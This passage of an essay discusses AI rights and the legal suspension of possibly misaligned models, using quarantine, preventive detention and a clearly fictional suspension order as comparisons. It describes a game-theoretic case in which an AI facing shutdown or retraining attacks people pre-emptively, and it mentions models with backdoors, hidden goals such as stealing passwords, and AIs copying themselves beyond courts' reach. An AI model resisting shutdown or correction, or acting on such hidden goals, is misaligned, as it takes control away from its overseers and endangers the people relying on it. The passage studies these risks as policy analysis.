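Bengio's concern about a whole class of systems is harder to answer. If 1,000 copies of a model have separate memories, the law might treat them as 1,000 persons, each entitled to the individual assessment that Connecticut failed to give its travelers. The hearings could take months. But because the copies have identical weights, most of the evidence would be the same for all of them, and a court could decide once whether the model was dangerous. It would then need to assess each copy only on what differed, such as which computer systems it could reach.

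He is also correct that a right to continued existence would rule out deletion, the most reliable remedy. Suspension is less reliable because somebody could steal or restart the stored model. The post on his essay accepts that requiring proportionate measures could leave a smaller margin for error, and treats this as another reason not to build such AIs. Bengio and Elmoznino reach the same practical conclusion and want developers to build systems that seem and function more like tools.

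Hoel and Aguirre object more broadly that almost any right for AI would gradually lead to people losing power. A good suspension procedure would not answer this objection, because their worry is about the rights that would come next.

### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) share Bengio's concern for safety but want to give some AIs more rights. They consider AIs that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and whose goals conflict with human ones. Under current law, a developer owns such an AI and has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to attack first too. The table shows the payoffs Salib and Goldstein use to illustrate this, where "attack" includes shutting the AI down.

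| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it also attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

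A right not to be switched off might not change this. Suppose the law let people exploit an obedient AI but not destroy it, so that the AI got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AI would do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to stop it from fighting. They would keep less than 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone, and it would then attack.

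Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm instead. Each trade in their model is worth 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 a successful attack would bring. The result assumes that people still have something to sell and that the AI cannot win a conflict while losing little itself. Even then, each side would do better to attack if it expected the other to, so cooperation depends on trust.

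Suspending an AI on suspicion could damage that trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that people who only temporarily disabled a misaligned AI should expect retaliation, which gives them an incentive to make the shutdown permanent. Alexander and Simon reply that an AI has less reason to resist if the law guarantees that it will restart. But a suspended AI can't resist or withhold its work, so people could break the guarantee most easily during the suspension, when the AI depends on it. The guarantee would be more credible if an independent agent could enforce it in court, and if people expected to benefit from the AI's return.

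Salib and Goldstein think rights would rarely stop people from acting against a dangerous AI, because an attempted takeover would unite people against it. That may be true after an attack, but it leaves open how to treat a well-behaved AI whose training history is suspect. Their proposed legal duties are more useful here. The law could require an AI to cooperate with monitoring, keep records of its computing and share copies of its weights. Investigators could then learn a good deal before having to suspend it.

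### When the danger lies in the AI's choices

A deeper objection is that quarantine is the wrong comparison. A person with Ebola can infect others without meaning to, whereas a misaligned AI would do harm through its own decisions. Confining someone because of what they might choose to do is preventive detention, which many people find much harder to justify than quarantine.

Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, notes that both practices restrict movement and contact with other people, and that both confine people who do not deserve it. The preventive detention he discusses applies to offenders whose past crimes no longer justify further punishment. An AI that is under suspicion but has done nothing wrong has an even stronger claim to be left alone.

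In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argues from quarantine that preventive detention outside the criminal law might be legitimate under certain conditions. If the state may confine a blameless carrier to protect others, it needs a reason to treat an equally dangerous person differently. On this view, officials could suspend an AI, whether or not its danger came from a choice, if the risk was as great and as well supported as the risk that justifies a quarantine. The weak point would again be estimating the AI's risk.

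The legal philosopher Alec Walen argues that the state owes responsible adults a presumption that they will choose to obey the law. It may police them and punish their crimes, but it may not detain them for long periods on the basis of a statistical prediction that they will commit one. People can lose this presumption by committing a serious crime, and it does not cover those who cannot control their conduct or whom the law cannot hold accountable. Quarantine is compatible with the presumption because a contagious person is dangerous even if she makes good choices.

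Walen's view is a serious problem for the off-switch proposal. An AI that met Alexander and Simon's criteria could reason morally and keep promises, so the presumption would protect it. The comparison with quarantine is therefore weakest for the AIs with the best claim to rights. An exception might apply to an AI that could copy itself beyond the reach of any court. Salib and Goldstein's proposals would narrow that exception, because an AI with property and contracts could lose them as a penalty.

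Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso argue that nobody deserves blame or punishment, because people's characters and choices come from causes beyond their control. In their view, society may still confine dangerous people for the same reason that it may quarantine carriers of a disease, but it must do no more than safety requires and must try to rehabilitate the people it confines. In *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, Farina, Lavazza and Levin treat the two views as largely the same theory.

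This theory fits AI unusually well, since a model did not choose its training data. Officials would not have to decide whether the model was responsible for its goals. But the theory allows confinement for as long as the danger lasts, and suspicion of an AI might never go away. The duty to rehabilitate offers some protection, though rehabilitating an AI could mean retraining that changed its values.

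The risk from a disease can also depend on a person's choices, so the contrast between disease and choice is not sharp. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), which Alexander and Simon cite, the European Court of Human Rights considered the confinement of a man with HIV. Whether he infected anyone depended largely on his sexual choices. The court did not forbid confinement in such cases, but it ruled against Sweden because the authorities had not shown that confining him was a last resort. Even the case for confining Hickox was partly about choices, since monitoring works only if the person cooperates.

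Some hidden misalignment is more like an infection. A model may be unable to detect a backdoor that someone has planted in it, so good intentions would not make it safe. Walen's presumption is most relevant to an AI that secretly plans to deceive its users, because that AI would be acting on its own goals.

Officials who know only that a model had a misaligned teacher cannot tell which problem they face, if any. This favors a short suspension while they investigate. Walen's argument is mainly about long detention, and police can already hold a responsible adult briefly on probable cause. If the investigation finds a harmful goal, officials have evidence about the AI itself. If it finds nothing, Walen's view requires them to release the AI, but Schoeman's view and the quarantine model might let them continue the suspension if the remaining risk was high enough.

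### What a pause takes away

Alexander and Simon compare suspension to a dreamless sleep in which the sleeper does not age. A suspended AI feels nothing and, they argue, loses no future opportunities. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing*, an earlier statement of the same approach, called suspended animation a "severe violation of the AI's rights" that public safety could nonetheless justify.

The newer view is more plausible for a week's suspension than for a year's. An AI's circumstances can change while its state is preserved. Its customers may find another supplier, and a patient it was helping may die. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. A month's suspension would deprive it of a month of discoveries. Extra computing power afterward could make up for them, whereas Hickox could never recover the weekend she spent in quarantine.

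Whether a suspended AI can resume depends on what the developer keeps. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon cite this as evidence that storage is affordable. But as they describe it, the commitment covers only weights, and an AI person would also need its memory. The commitment is also voluntary, as was Anthropic's promise to pause training, which the company dropped three months after making this commitment. A legal right to continued existence would need a stronger guarantee, such as a backup held by someone other than the developer.

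The investigation might intrude on the AI more than the pause does. Auditors learn about a model by running it, often as many copies in invented situations. If each copy counted as a person, deleting it after a test could violate its right to exist. The right Alexander and Simon propose also includes a single, unified identity, which copying might infringe. Reading an AI's weights raises a privacy question, which they leave for later work. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights because secrecy could hide new capabilities. Their position is easier to defend at least during a suspension, since auditors need that access.

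Retraining is the most serious intrusion. Alexander and Simon compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it very closely. An AI that resumed with its memories intact but with different values might not have survived in the sense that matters to it. A court should therefore decide on retraining separately, after the investigation has found something to correct.

### What society owes a suspended AI

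People in quarantine give up their liberty for everyone else's benefit. Under the principle of reciprocity in public health ethics, society owes them support in return, even if no one made a mistake. The states fell well short of this in 2014. Ryan Boyko depended on gift cards for food in Connecticut, and Hickox's later settlement with New Jersey included no money.

Most AIs suspended on suspicion would be harmless. If an AI had a 1 percent chance of being dangerous before an audit, even most of those the audit flagged would probably be harmless. Suspended AIs should therefore receive support automatically. Requiring them to prove official misconduct first would repeat the problem of qualified immunity.

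A suspended AI needs secure storage, a guaranteed restart and more time to meet its contracts, rather than the food and bed a quarantined person needs. It might also need compensation for lost income, but the money would be useful to it only if the law let it own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Otherwise, the developer would probably receive any payment, even though the AI bore the loss.

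The developer should often pay. Unlike Hickox, who was exposed because she volunteered to treat Ebola patients, a model is exposed because its developer chose the data or the teacher. Making the developer pay would encourage more careful training and let the authority act without worrying about its budget. But it could also encourage developers to keep poor records, because an unrecorded exposure is hard to prove. The law would therefore have to make the penalty for missing records at least as large as the payment.

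### An illustrative suspension order

The order below is an illustration. The AI, its developer, the authority and all the figures are fictional, and no current law would support such an order.

*Order suspending the AI person Larkspur, June 2*

1. Exposure: Larkspur maintains software for 40 hospitals. In March its developer, Corvane, trained it on 60,000 answers from Teasel, a model with the same base model. On May 28, investigators found that Teasel had a hidden goal of stealing passwords. Larkspur has shown no sign of this goal in 2 million recorded tasks.
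2. Reasons: The Authority estimates that Larkspur has a 1 to 10 percent chance of being misaligned. It could disable hospital systems without warning. The Authority considered having staff approve each action, but they do not yet know what to look for.
3. Suspension: Corvane must stop every copy of Larkspur by 6:00 p.m. today. It must preserve each copy's weights, memory and unfinished work, and deposit a sealed backup with the court.
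4. Time limit: This order ends after 14 days. A judge may extend it once, by up to 28 days, if the Authority presents new evidence about Larkspur itself.
5. Tests: Within ten days, independent auditors must examine the training data, compare Larkspur with its version from before March and search for hidden triggers. They must run the same tests on harmless models, without knowing which is which, and report their false alarms. They may wake Larkspur only in isolation. They may not make test copies or retrain it without the consent of its representative or a judge's permission.
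6. Hearing: A judge will hear the case within 72 hours. Larkspur's chosen representative, who is independent of Corvane, may see the evidence and question witnesses. The Authority must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the exposure occurred and that no milder measure would protect the hospitals.
7. Release: When the order ends, Corvane must restart Larkspur from its saved state. A judge may restrict its work for a further 90 days. Any longer suspension requires a new case and proof that Larkspur is misaligned.
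8. Compensation: Corvane must pay Larkspur $600 for each day of suspension, equal to its average daily income. The Authority must pay instead if it lacked reasonable grounds. If a judge finds Larkspur misaligned, the court will hold the money. Larkspur's contract deadlines move back by the length of the suspension.

The Authority has to prove the exposure and the need for suspension, but not that Larkspur is misaligned, because the tests are meant to find out whether it is. A 14-day suspension would cost Corvane $8,400 in payments to Larkspur, probably far less than Corvane would lose in business from the hospitals.

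The release term is the hardest to defend. Misalignment has no incubation period, so 14 days without running would not make Larkspur any safer. If the tests found nothing and were as accurate as Egler and colleagues' audits, its risk would fall from 1–10 percent to 0.4–4.7 percent. The remaining risk would probably be higher than that, because their auditor struggled most with this kind of exposure.

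A risk of nearly 5 percent is high for an AI that can disable 40 hospitals. A judge might reasonably restart Larkspur but keep it away from hospital systems for the 90 days. Alexander and Simon's approach would allow the suspension to continue with regular reviews. That would protect the hospitals better, but Larkspur might never run again if reviewers kept it suspended whenever any suspicion remained, because no existing test could remove all suspicion.
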